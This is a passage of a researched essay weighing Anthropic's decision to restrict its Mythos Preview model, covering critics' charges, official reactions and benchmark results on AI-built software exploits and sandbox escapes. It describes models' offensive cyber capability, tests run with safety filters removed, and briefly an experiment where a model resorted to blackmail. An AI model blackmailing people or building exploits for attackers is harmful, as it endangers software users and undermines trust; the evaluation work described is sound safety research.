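Anthropic probably helped its case more by loosening the confidentiality agreements in May than by what it said. The change let Glasswing partners describe their results in public, so readers no longer had to rely on the company alone. The partners were still not disinterested, but they could report on their own software, which they knew better than Anthropic did.

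### Was the warning a sales pitch?

OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman made this charge in Core Memory's 21 April podcast episode, *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026). He called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing" and compared it to telling people "We have built a bomb" and then selling them a shelter, "but only if we pick you as a customer".

Reports differ on the price Altman gave for the shelter. Neowin, which took the quotation from Business Insider, reports that he said $100 million, while others give $100 billion. Core Memory's page for the episode has no transcript that would settle it. The lower figure is much more likely, because Altman was presumably alluding to the $100 million in usage credits for Glasswing that Anthropic had announced two weeks earlier.

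If so, the joke is unfair in one respect, since Anthropic was giving those credits away. But Altman's comparison also has a more serious point, which is that Anthropic built the dangerous model itself and then offered protection against it. Anthropic's best answer is Clark's forecast that others would soon build such models anyway, in which case the protection was worth having whoever offered it. That answer works only if the forecast was right, and Altman was unusually well placed to know how close his own company was to building one.

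Altman conceded that some of the danger was real but objected to how Anthropic used it. He was also a competitor. Six days before the podcast came out, *Anthropic's Mythos is a wake-up call for AI* (Albergotti, 2026) had described OpenAI's new GPT-5.4-Cyber, together with Mythos, as a step up in AI capability. Customers who thought Anthropic was merely frightening them into buying might well have turned to OpenAI. Altman's commercial interest is a reason to check his claim against other evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false.

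Entrepreneur Loop's *Is Anthropic's "Too Dangerous to Release" Claim Just Brilliant AI Safety Marketing Strategy?* quotes David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, as saying that Anthropic habitually accompanied a new model with a study showing the worst outcome the technology could lead to. His example was an earlier experiment in which a model resorted to blackmail in an invented scenario. Sacks said that Anthropic had prompted the model more than 200 times to get that result, which he called "clearly reverse engineered" to make headlines.

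He then made an exception for Mythos Preview, saying of the hacking claims, "I actually think that this one is more on the legitimate side." There is a good reason to treat the two cases differently. If a model blackmails someone once in 200 attempts, researchers should report how rare that is. But an attacker who needs an exploit would also use the model repeatedly, and one success in 200 attempts may be enough.

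Sacks was not neutral either. The administration he had advised had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its technology for "any lawful purpose", and the two sides were fighting over the label in court. His concession is more telling than his criticism because he had little to gain by helping Anthropic.

Critics who called the withholding a sales tactic often brought up GPT-2. Entrepreneur Loop notes that Amodei and Clark both worked at OpenAI in February 2019, when it withheld that model for fear that people would use it to produce mass misinformation. OpenAI released the full version that November, after smaller versions had not led to the harm it feared. This history is a fair reason for caution about forecasts from Amodei and Clark, who were among the people behind the Mythos decision. It is weak evidence about Mythos Preview itself,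 because that model found flaws that developers could check and did patch, while GPT-2 produced passable text.

The cheerful presentation annoyed people too. Alex Stamos, another security expert, mocked Anthropic's "marketing schtick" and compared it to announcing the nuclear bomb in "a cute little Calvin and Hobbes cartoon". The comparison suggests that he took the threat seriously, and he seems to have been objecting to how Anthropic presented it.

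Others suspected ordinary commercial motives. *Against Credulous AI Hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents the warning as publicity before a share listing for a model that was not ready for sale. In *The Myth about Mythos*, a member of the Privacy Guides forum who had been listening to Newport's podcast guessed that the model was slightly better than the last one but so demanding to run that Anthropic had to ration it and charge more. This guess had some basis, since Anthropic's leaked drafts had described the model as very expensive to serve.

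In its most defensible form, the charge is that the danger was real but Anthropic presented it in whatever way helped the company most. Anthropic could have let AISI announce the findings and arranged access for partners quietly. Instead it built a website that looked like a product launch, with famous company names and a price list. The leak of 26 March weakens this argument a little, because by April the public knew the model existed, and silence would have led to rumors. But the leaked draft was already launch copy, so Anthropic had been planning publicity before the leak.

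Anthropic does not seem to have replied directly to Altman or Sacks in April or May. The closest thing to a reply was another remark by Amodei on 5 May. After saying that the risks were very real, he added, "This is why we took the actions we did," which American Banker took to mean limiting access and sharing his concerns with the federal government. The remark restates the motive that critics doubted, and since an honest or a cynical company would say the same thing, it gives them no reason to change their minds.

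### Does choosing who gets access concentrate power?

Perry Metzger, the chairman of Alliance for the Future, a Washington policy group, made this charge sarcastically. "You'd better carefully pay for access to Glasswing or get in on it," he said, because only Anthropic was responsible enough to decide who should have the model. "They're the experts, after all." He also said the warning had made excitement about Mythos as a product "spread like wildfire." Entrepreneur Loop, which reported both remarks, gives no date or occasion for them. Metzger doesn't say in either remark whether he thought the danger was real.

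Altman made the same complaint in his line about picking customers, and LeCun had been making a version of it for some time. While still at Meta, LeCun suggested that Amodei might have a "huge superiority complex" and think that only he was enlightened enough to have access to AI, as The Decoder reported in *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*. LeCun said this before Mythos Preview existed, so his remark shows a long-standing disagreement about who should control AI rather than a judgment on the decision of 7 April.

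JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners that Anthropic named. It could search its software for flaws with a tool that most of its smaller competitors could not buy, though they faced the same attackers. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told a meeting of financial regulators in late April that banks "of all sizes have expressed concern about access to the Mythos model," according to Banking Dive. Bowman was not accusing Anthropic of anything, and she acknowledged in the same speech that criminals could use the model to find and exploit weaknesses. But if Anthropic was right about the danger, its choice of partners partly determined which banks could prepare for it.

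A bank that Anthropic had left out could not simply go elsewhere, either, because in April, by Anthropic's own account, no other company offered as good a model. This distinguishes the charge from an ordinary complaint about a company choosing its customers, since customers who are turned away can usually go to a competitor.

Some critics went further and accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it was shaping the industry's rules in its own favor. Entrepreneur Loop reports that Anthropic denied this and pointed out that Glasswing included direct competitors such as Google and Microsoft. This would be the most direct reply to any of the four charges, but the article does not quote the denial, date it or say who made it, so it needs a better source before anyone relies on it. The argument has some force, because Anthropic could have excluded its main competitors and did not. But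 Google and Microsoft are among the largest companies in the world, so their inclusion does little to reassure a small bank.

General statements by Clark and Amodei bear on the question of power. On 13 April Clark told the Semafor conference that Anthropic was discussing Mythos with the Trump administration despite their dispute over military contracts, and that "the government has to know about this stuff". Amodei said he had had a good meeting about the risks with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Telling the government about a decision does not give it a say, and neither man said that officials had any part in choosing the partners.

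On 5 May Amodei also rejected the idea that the government should approve AI models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. He said the agency "slows down medical progress a lot" and preferred the example of the car industry, where companies can innovate but must meet safety standards. Lichtenberg reports that Amodei and Dimon both wanted a consistent process that applied equally to every company.

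Amodei's opposition to a slow and expensive approval process is modest evidence against the accusation of regulatory capture, because such a process would probably hurt small developers more than Anthropic. It doesn't address Metzger's complaint, which was about something Anthropic could do with no regulation at all. Amodei called the government's existing way of dealing with AI companies "a bit of an ad hoc process" that resembled regulation without being consistent. A bank that had asked for Mythos Preview and not received it might have said the same about Anthropic.

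## Why outside experts and officials supported the restriction

Several outsiders backed Anthropic's decision while doubting much of what the company said about the model. Gary Marcus, a leading skeptic, hadn't used Mythos Preview and bet that it was "probably not as bad as they say". But in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he also credited the company with "some admirable restraint" for not releasing a potentially dangerous technology. These views are consistent, because someone can think a danger is unlikely and still want a company to wait.

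### Acting before anyone has proof

In Mashable's *Is Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing a PR stunt?* (2026), Div Garg, a Stanford AI researcher who founded AGI, Inc., called limited access "precisely what you want a business to do in such a scenario". He said that an unchecked release would have led to worse outcomes, though he granted that "you could argue it didn't need a public announcement". Howie Xu, an executive at the security company Gen, told Mashable that he didn't go to bed worrying about a kid hacking the power grid with Mythos, but that "even a fractional probability of a serious incident is too much".

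Both men were comparing two possible mistakes. If Anthropic holds back a harmless model, customers wait a few months for a useful product, and the company can fix the mistake by releasing it. If Anthropic releases a dangerous model, it can still switch the model off, because it runs on Anthropic's servers, but it can't take back the exploits attackers have already built. The second mistake would probably do far more harm, so waiting can make sense even when the model is probably harmless.

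An example with invented numbers illustrates this reasoning. Suppose a general release would do $10 billion of damage if Anthropic is right about the model and none if it is wrong, and there is a 20% chance it is right. The expected cost of release is then $2 billion. Suppose also that a few months' delay would prevent all the damage but cost the public $500 million in lost work and research, whether or not the model is dangerous. The expected cost of waiting is $1.5 billion lower, even though there is an 80% chance that the delay is unnecessary.

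Waiting is worthwhile when p × s × H is greater than D, where p is the chance that the model is dangerous, s is the share of the damage that waiting prevents, H is the damage a dangerous model would do, and D is the loss caused by the delay.

| Chance of danger (p) | Share of damage prevented (s) | Expected damage prevented | Cost of delay (D) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | $2 billion | $500 million | Wait |
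| 20% | 50% | $1 billion | $500 million | Wait |
| 4% | 100% | $400 million | $500 million | Release |
| 20% | 10% | $200 million | $500 million | Release |

If waiting prevents all the damage, the argument for it fails when the chance of danger is below 5%. At a 20% chance, it fails when the delay costs more than $2 billion. If waiting prevents only half the damage, perhaps because a competitor releases a similar model anyway, those limits become 10% and $1 billion. At $250 million a month, the delay would reach the $1 billion limit after four months, though the limit would be higher if the extra time prevented more damage.

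AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos #2* that "all alternatives were vastly worse", but the alternatives he discussed were using the model's hacking ability and releasing the model to everyone. Anthropic might also have sold the model in April with filters that blocked requests for exploits. If the filters would have stopped 90% of the damage, as in the last row of the table, withholding the model would have prevented only the remaining 10%, and the delay would have done more harm than it prevented. Supporters who argue that wrongly releasing the model would be worse than wrongly withholding it therefore still need evidence of how much damage the filters would have stopped.

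The argument is also easy to abuse. Taken literally, Xu's remark would rule out releasing almost anything. Someone who raises the imagined damage from $10 billion to $1 trillion can justify the same delay at a probability of 0.05%, and an estimate that small is hard to disprove. Delay can also reduce security, not just convenience. If a hospital suffers an attack that Mythos Preview would have helped it prevent, that loss is part of D.

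Supporters also cannot easily settle the matter by pointing to the outcome, because nobody can observe a disaster that a precaution prevented, or be sure that there would have been one. Zac Hill, whom Zvi quotes, compared the decision to that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm.

### A large but limited stock of flaws

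Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook and Yahoo who now works for the security firm Corridor, mocked the way Anthropic presented the model but told Platformer that Project Glasswing was "a big deal, and really necessary". He expected open-weight models to catch up at finding bugs in about six months, after which any ransomware gang could find and exploit flaws cheaply without leaving traces for the police. GLM-5.3 arrived within that time, so his forecast was more accurate than Jack Clark's.

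Stamos described two scenarios. In the optimistic one, AI is "one step past human capabilities", and defenders face a huge but finite pool of flaws that they can find and fix. In the pessimistic one, every new model reveals kinds of flaws that nobody had imagined. He didn't choose between them and said it was hard to predict the results of superhuman thinking.

Suppose the dental booking program contains 100 flaws that Mythos Preview can find, and the firm fixes 90 of them during its head start. In the optimistic scenario, an attacker who later gets a similar or slightly better model has about ten left to find. In the pessimistic scenario, next year's model finds another 100 that Mythos Preview could not. The repairs still protect the firm against attackers with the older model, but the firm needs another head start to fix the new flaws. So the April decision could have been right even in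 the pessimistic scenario, but developers would have to restrict each new model for a while, and the public would have to wait each time.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues for the optimistic scenario. It reports that Mozilla's team had seen no bug from Mythos Preview that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. The developers build Firefox in modules so that people can reason about it, which they think limits how strange its flaws can be. Until now, an attacker could search for months for a single flaw that the defenders had missed. Mozilla argues that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can find them all if finding flaws takes little effort, which would remove the attacker's advantage.

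Mozilla knows its own product well, but it was working with Anthropic and had early access to the model. Its experience with one browser also can't show what later models will find in other software. A footnote to the same post acknowledges that as AI writes more code, programs may become too complex for people to understand, and the difficulty of finding bugs may grow as quickly as the tools improve.

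Even if the number of vulnerabilities is finite, fixing them all would take a long time. Tal Kollender, who runs the security firm Remedio, told Mashable that the industry was already overwhelmed with tools that detect vulnerabilities. By 22 May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and the company said progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them. That total is consistent with either of Stamos's scenarios. A better test would be to run a newer model on code that defenders had already cleaned up with Mythos Preview and count the flaws it found.

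### What officials knew in April

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies how people use AI, thought the reaction of large institutions was a reason to take the warning seriously. In a post on X quoted in gentic.news' *Ethan Mollick Defends Anthropic's 'Mythos' AI Risk Warning* (2026), he pointed out that these organizations employ experts "who would rather not be worried about a new cybersecurity risk". He also thought anyone who had used the latest AI coding tools would find the warning believable, and he doubted that telling the government a product is dangerous would do much to sell it to companies.

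People who accept an unwelcome conclusion often have good reasons. But institutions' reactions add to the evidence only if those institutions had some information of their own and weren't simply repeating what Anthropic had told them.

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs at the Treasury, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry meeting. The officials wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Some of Bloomberg's sources said Powell's presence signaled a concern about the financial system as a whole, separate from the administration's quarrel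 with Anthropic.

A source told Reuters that Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the launch, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Anthropic told Platformer that it had briefed the federal cybersecurity agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and had offered to help the government evaluate the model. It wasn't clear whether the government was accepting the offer. Some US authorities apparently had access to the model by mid-April, but the Treasury was still seeking it on 14 April. Bessent and Powell therefore probably relied mainly on Anthropic's account, perhaps with advice from specialists elsewhere in government.

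Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the release "until our officials have figured everything out". His account gave the government a larger role than Anthropic's did, which presented the restriction as the company's own choice. The remarks that Bloomberg quotes contain no details of any agreement, so they are weak evidence that officials had examined the model themselves.

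On 14 April, Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), called Anthropic's handling of Mythos "a good example of a responsible company" recognizing that its product could do great harm in the wrong hands, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). The next day, a source told Reuters that ECB supervisors were still gathering information about the model, according to Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026). The Irish Times also reported complaints from European regulators and executives, most of whom had not been able to test the model. Lagarde could reasonably approve of Anthropic's conduct, but her approval doesn't show that the company's claims were correct.

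On 14 April, after meeting Anthropic that morning, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called working with defenders first "the responsible path" and said it gave them "a head start" (Global News, *Canada's AI minister says Anthropic withholding Mythos is 'responsible'*, 2026). Anthropic had used the phrase "a head start" in its leaked draft. Solomon was also working with Canadian cybersecurity officials, according to Karadeglija's *AI Minister to meet with Anthropic on cyber risks posed by Mythos* (2026).

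But Osman and Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Canada can withstand cybersecurity risks posed by Mythos, Solomon says* that no Canadian department or company had access to the model. Solomon wouldn't tell them whether he had asked for it. He said he was confident in the government's defenses after the meeting, though he had also been confident before it. Canada's cybersecurity agency got access seven weeks later, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*.

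Other officials were worried but did not endorse Anthropic's choice. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called the model "a very serious challenge for all of us" and said regulators needed to evaluate the threat quickly. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, wanted to prevent misuse but also for all relevant institutions to have access, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026).

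Britain had the best independent evidence because AISI had tested the model and published its results on 13 April. Lagarde and Solomon could have read those results before they spoke, but neither mentioned them in the remarks that the Irish Times and Global News published.

Two experts who spoke to Scientific American gave reasons to doubt Mollick's assumption that institutions would rather not raise an alarm. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, said security chiefs and vendors have "a rational incentive" to point out how severe the consequences could be. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said organizations rarely "suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity".

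Officials face similar incentives. An official who ignores a correct warning may lose their job, which is much worse than wasting an afternoon on a needless meeting. They were probably comparing these two mistakes, so their reaction may show only that they thought the danger was worth preparing for, not that they thought it was likely.

### Supporters with and without a stake

Anthropic had chosen many of the people who could test the model. Anthony Grieco, the security chief of launch partner Cisco, said in a statement released with the announcement that AI had "crossed a threshold". Akamai, a security vendor that also participated, praised Anthropic as "a leader in the responsible development of frontier AI". Zvi put a lot of weight on such statements and wrote that if all the major security firms working with Anthropic said the danger was real, he believed it.

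The partners' testimony has some value, because they could run the model on their own code and would be embarrassed if the claims proved false. But they also received free credits, and some sell protection against the attacks they warned about. The flaws they confirmed and patched are better evidence than their statements.

Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, was not a partner. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), he admitted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, which counts against Mollick's point about sales pitches. He still thought extra time for trusted teams was "a reasonable trade-off". He also checked one of Anthropic's claims by finding the OpenBSD patch in public records and confirming that the code around it was 27 years old.

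Willison also quoted two maintainers of open-source software. Greg Kroah-Hartman of Linux said that AI-generated bug reports had recently gone from obvious junk to real findings, and Daniel Stenberg of the data-transfer tool curl said he was spending hours a day on such reports. Both were describing AI tools in general. If many of the reports came from models already on sale, they show that maintainers needed help, but not that withholding Mythos Preview would keep attackers from finding flaws.

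Bruce Schneier criticized the publicity but had some sympathy for the restriction. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, published on 13 April 2026, he called the announcement "very much a PR play" that had worked. Four days later, he and David Lie called the decision to hold the model back "evidence of seriousness" in their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*.

Schneier and Lie also had a technical reason for giving large vendors access first. Language models do best on code that resembles their training data, such as popular browsers and the Linux kernel, so the vendors of that software could use Mythos Preview to patch it before attackers caught up. The model would probably find less on its own in medical devices or industrial control systems, but an attacker who knew those fields could supply the missing expertise. Schneier and Lie therefore wanted academic researchers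 and outside specialists to also have access, and didn't think a private company should decide alone which systems to defend first.

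## Could Mythos Preview build attacks that other models could not?

Anthropic's case for withholding Mythos Preview depends on exploit development, so the most important test results compare the model's exploits with what models already on sale could build.

There is strong evidence that Mythos Preview could do more than those models, though much of it arrived after the decision. Its lead over the models released in the following weeks, especially OpenAI's GPT-5.5, is harder to judge and depends partly on whether the testers left the usual security protections on.

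### Anthropic's Firefox test

The most striking number in April came from a test that Anthropic designed, ran and graded itself. Opus 4.6 had earlier found flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser that Mozilla fixed in version 148. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 categories of crashes from that work, along with Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs inside web pages. The model had to build an exploit that read a secret and copied it to another directory, which a web page should never be able to do. It made five attempts from each category, or 250 in all. Each attempt earned a full mark if the model ran its own code and half a mark if it gained partial control.

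Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, a success rate of 72.4%. Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts at an earlier, less formal version of the task.

But Anthropic found that almost all of the 181 exploits relied on the same two flaws, whichever category the model had started from. When Anthropic removed the crashes from those two flaws and repeated the test, the rate of full success reportedly fell below 5%. (Anthropic put the percentages in charts. In its written account of the second test, it said only that Mythos Preview "continues to outperform past models".) In total, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, and not reliably.

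So the 72.4% measures how reliably Mythos Preview could pick out the best flaws from a set and exploit them. That matters because an attacker with fifty crashes to choose from needs only one to work, but it is a poor guide to the share of Firefox's flaws that the model could turn into attacks. *Against Credulous AI Hype* quotes a write-up by Rob Wiblin, which said that Opus 4.6 could convert a Firefox bug into something harmful 1% of the time and Mythos Preview 72% of the time. The post calls this "selective and misleading", which is fair if readers took it to mean that the model could exploit 72% of the bugs.

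Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model, scored higher without the two best flaws. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic guessed that Sonnet had recognized those flaws as promising and used up its attempts on them without success.

Anthropic's own description of the test confirms Marcus's complaint that it lacked sandboxing. flyingpenguin made the criticism more bluntly: "The Firefox test is not Firefox." Firefox normally runs a page's code in a process with very few permissions, and an attacker who takes over that process still needs a second exploit to escape it and reach the user's files. Anthropic left out this barrier and several others, so none of the 181 exploits would have taken over the computer of someone browsing with Firefox.

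The complaint that Opus 4.6 had already found the flaws is weaker, because supplying the flaws let Anthropic measure exploit development separately from vulnerability discovery. The missing protections also barely weaken the comparison between models, since Opus 4.6 nearly always failed even without them. But the test did not show whether Mythos Preview would keep its lead with the protections in place, and nobody outside Anthropic could check that in April. Cheng and colleagues later acknowledged that no public exploit benchmark at the time had been difficult enough to measure what the model could do.

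### What the UK government found in April

The best outside evidence that month came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested the model on tasks of its own. Some were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a flawed system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

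AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising whole attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 came second with an average of 16 steps.

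Three successes in ten attempts is weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6. If the two models had been equally good, and three of their twenty attempts had succeeded, there would still have been about a one in ten chance that all three were Mythos Preview's. The average number of steps is better evidence because it uses every attempt. It may also understate what Mythos Preview could do, since AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens and the model was still improving as it approached the cap.

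The ranges were easier than real networks because they had no active defenders, no defensive software, and no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target. The model also failed to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

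A range is also an indirect test of exploit development. The outside testers whose results appear in Anthropic's system card said their ranges contained outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials. An attacker can get far through such a network by combining known weaknesses, without developing new exploits. The clearest failure at exploit development in the April evidence came when the same testers asked Mythos Preview to break out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches, and it found no new exploits.

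### Why GPT-5.5 seemed to have caught up

AISI soon tested GPT-5.5 too, and it looked about equal to Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, slightly below the 73% AISI had first published for it. The next best model, GPT-5.4, passed 52.4%. GPT-5.5 also finished "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that AISI, like Anthropic, attributed such skill to general progress in AI rather than to special training.

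This was awkward for Anthropic, whose case for a head start needed rivals to be further behind. But the comparison had two problems.

AISI had not tested the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and Epoch AI explained in June that several early comparisons had used an older, weaker checkpoint. Skeptics who said that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview were right about that checkpoint.

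AISI later got access to a newer checkpoint and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May. This version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, the first time any model had completed the second range. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts and had never finished "Cooling Tower". With ten attempts each, the gap could still be partly luck, though the newer checkpoint did better on both ranges. As before, neither range had defenders.

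Some of the tests had also become too easy to separate the two models. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview ten times on each of 35 challenges from Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges, and the model succeeded every time. The same was true of the six tasks in AISI's narrow suite that take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, while GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt and did the same on the sixth once AISI lifted a token limit.

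In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both performed well above that trend. AISI could not tell whether the two results were an isolated jump or the start of faster progress, but GPT-5.5's result makes it hard to argue that only Anthropic had made the jump.

### Exploiting known flaws in Chrome's engine

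Researchers published two harder tests in May, both designed to measure exploit development directly. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) used 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome and many other programs. Google pays $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws.

Earlier benchmarks mostly counted a crash as a success. Lee and Brumley instead divided the work into 16 capabilities, arranged in five tiers. In the lowest tier, a model only has to reach the faulty code. The higher tiers require it to trigger the flaw, gain some control over memory inside the engine, extend that control beyond the engine's internal sandbox, and finally run its own code. A program checks each capability, with no human or AI judge. It also changes the memory layout between rounds, so a model can't get credit by copying an address from a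 published exploit.

Each model got three tries per flaw, with up to 300 turns in each. Mythos Preview reached the top level, running its own code, on 18 of the 41 flaws. Lee and Brumley also ran a variant in which the test software prompted models that stalled or were running low on turns, and Mythos Preview succeeded on 16 flaws in that variant. Cheng and colleagues combined the two variants to get 21 of 41, the figure most reports used. That count is legitimate, but it gives the model six tries at each flaw.

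None of the eight models on public sale reached the top in either variant. Opus 4.7, which is newer than the Opus model on sale when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, gained some control inside the engine on 12 flaws but did not get past the internal sandbox in the main variant. GPT-5.5 got further, and with OpenAI's coding tool it used one flaw to run its own code. The benchmark's public leaderboard lists two such flaws for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. On average, Mythos Preview demonstrated 9.90 of the 16 capabilities with prompting, and GPT-5.5 5.51.

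Mythos Preview was also the most expensive model in the test, at about $204 a try against $51 for GPT-5.5. The 123 tries in the main variant would have cost about $25,000, or about $1,400 for each flaw it fully exploited, well below Google's reward. Lee and Brumley doubt that the other models would have caught up with a bigger budget, because those models stopped making progress with widely varying numbers of their 300 turns left.

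One of the exploits surprised Lee, who had once discussed the same plan with the person who wrote an existing exploit for that flaw. They had dismissed the plan as too complex. In comments that Cheng and colleagues quote, Lee wrote that Mythos Preview "executed this cleanly and flawlessly", with no public information on the technique.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark*, Brumley called ExploitBench "the first independent benchmark" of its kind. Its design was independent, but Anthropic ran the trials of all the Claude models itself and sent the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. This is weaker evidence than trials run entirely by outsiders, although the automatic scoring left Anthropic little room to favor its own model.

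ExploitBench answers part of Marcus's objection. Lee and Brumley kept V8's standard protections on, including the internal sandbox meant to confine a flaw to the engine's own memory. Mythos Preview's lead was largest in escaping that sandbox. Lee and Brumley did not test the separate sandbox that Chrome puts around each page's process, which is closer to what Anthropic had left out of the Firefox test. Cheng and colleagues compared full success on the benchmark to taking control of a browser tab, so an attacker would still need to do more to control the whole computer.

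The models also had a lot of help. They received the patch for each flaw, which points to the faulty lines, and they attacked one fixed build of the engine. Criminals also work from patches, but doing so is easier than exploiting a zero-day. Some of the flaws had public write-ups, and Lee and Brumley could not rule out that models remembered techniques from them. This may have raised the scores, but it doesn't easily explain why one model did so much better than eight others that could have learned from much of the same material.

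### A wider test with a closer result

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *ExploitGym*. Their 898 tasks cover 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each task, they gave the model a description of the flaw, an input that triggers it and two hours to build an exploit. They withheld the patch and, for the main results, turned off the standard defenses.

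A model succeeded if it retrieved a secret that it could reach only by running unauthorized code. Many models did this through a flaw other than the one in the task, often a nearby one that was easier to exploit. Wang and colleagues counted those cases separately to compare models on the same flaws. They then repeated the successful tasks with standard defenses on. Their results were as follows.

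| Model | Ran unauthorized code through any flaw | Used the intended flaw | Used the intended flaw with defenses on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview far outperformed the models of early April, exploiting ten times as many of the intended flaws as Opus 4.6 and nearly three times as many as GPT-5.4. With defenses on, Opus 4.6 no longer had any successes and GPT-5.4 had three. More time would not have helped Opus 4.6 much. In a longer trial, it made almost all its progress in the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours.

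GPT-5.5 came much closer. Counting successful attacks through any flaw, since attackers rarely care which one they use, Mythos Preview led by only 226 to 210. GPT-5.5 was ahead on the Linux kernel, where it exploited 22 of the intended flaws to Mythos Preview's 12, and 8 to 3 with defenses on. Wang and colleagues consider success on the kernel an especially important sign of advanced skill. Mythos Preview's advantage was clearest in ordinary programs and in V8. Its overall lead grew in relative terms with defenses on, when it had more than twice as many successes as GPT-5.5. It also exploited 56 flaws that no other model in the main trial did, compared with 26 for GPT-5.5.

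These numbers fit fairly well with Dario Amodei's guess in May that other American developers were one to three months behind, so Mythos Preview probably wasn't far ahead of other models for long.

Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 trials, in which a single AI judge, built on Opus 4.6, decided whether each exploit had used the intended flaw. For the other models, a second judge built on GPT-5.5 also assessed each exploit, and people settled any disagreements between the two. When Wang and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on 58 cases, the GPT-5.5 judge made no mistakes and the Opus 4.6 judge made two, both times crediting an exploit that had used an unrelated flaw.

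The humans had marked 28 of those cases as unrelated, so the Claude judge accepted about 7% of the exploits it should have rejected. If it did the same in the main test, roughly five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes shouldn't count. The sample is small, but the error would have to be several times larger to eliminate the lead over GPT-5.5.

Cheng and colleagues wrote that all models received identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had "adjusted prompting" in an additional file. They did not measure how much this helped. The adjustment could plausibly explain part of a gap of 37 tasks, and much less plausibly the gap between 157 and 15.

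The test also bears on whether Anthropic needed to withhold the model at all. Wang and colleagues had access to GPT-5.5 without its safety filters for the main trials. When they repeated the requests with OpenAI's standard filters on, the filters blocked every attempt to build an exploit, 88.2% of them before the model had used any tool. So by May, a competitor seems to have been selling a model of roughly similar skill while blocking at least the plainest requests for exploits. But Wang and colleagues did not try to trick the filters, as a determined criminal would, and the results for OpenAI's filters don't show how well Anthropic's worked in April.

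### Measuring the lead in months

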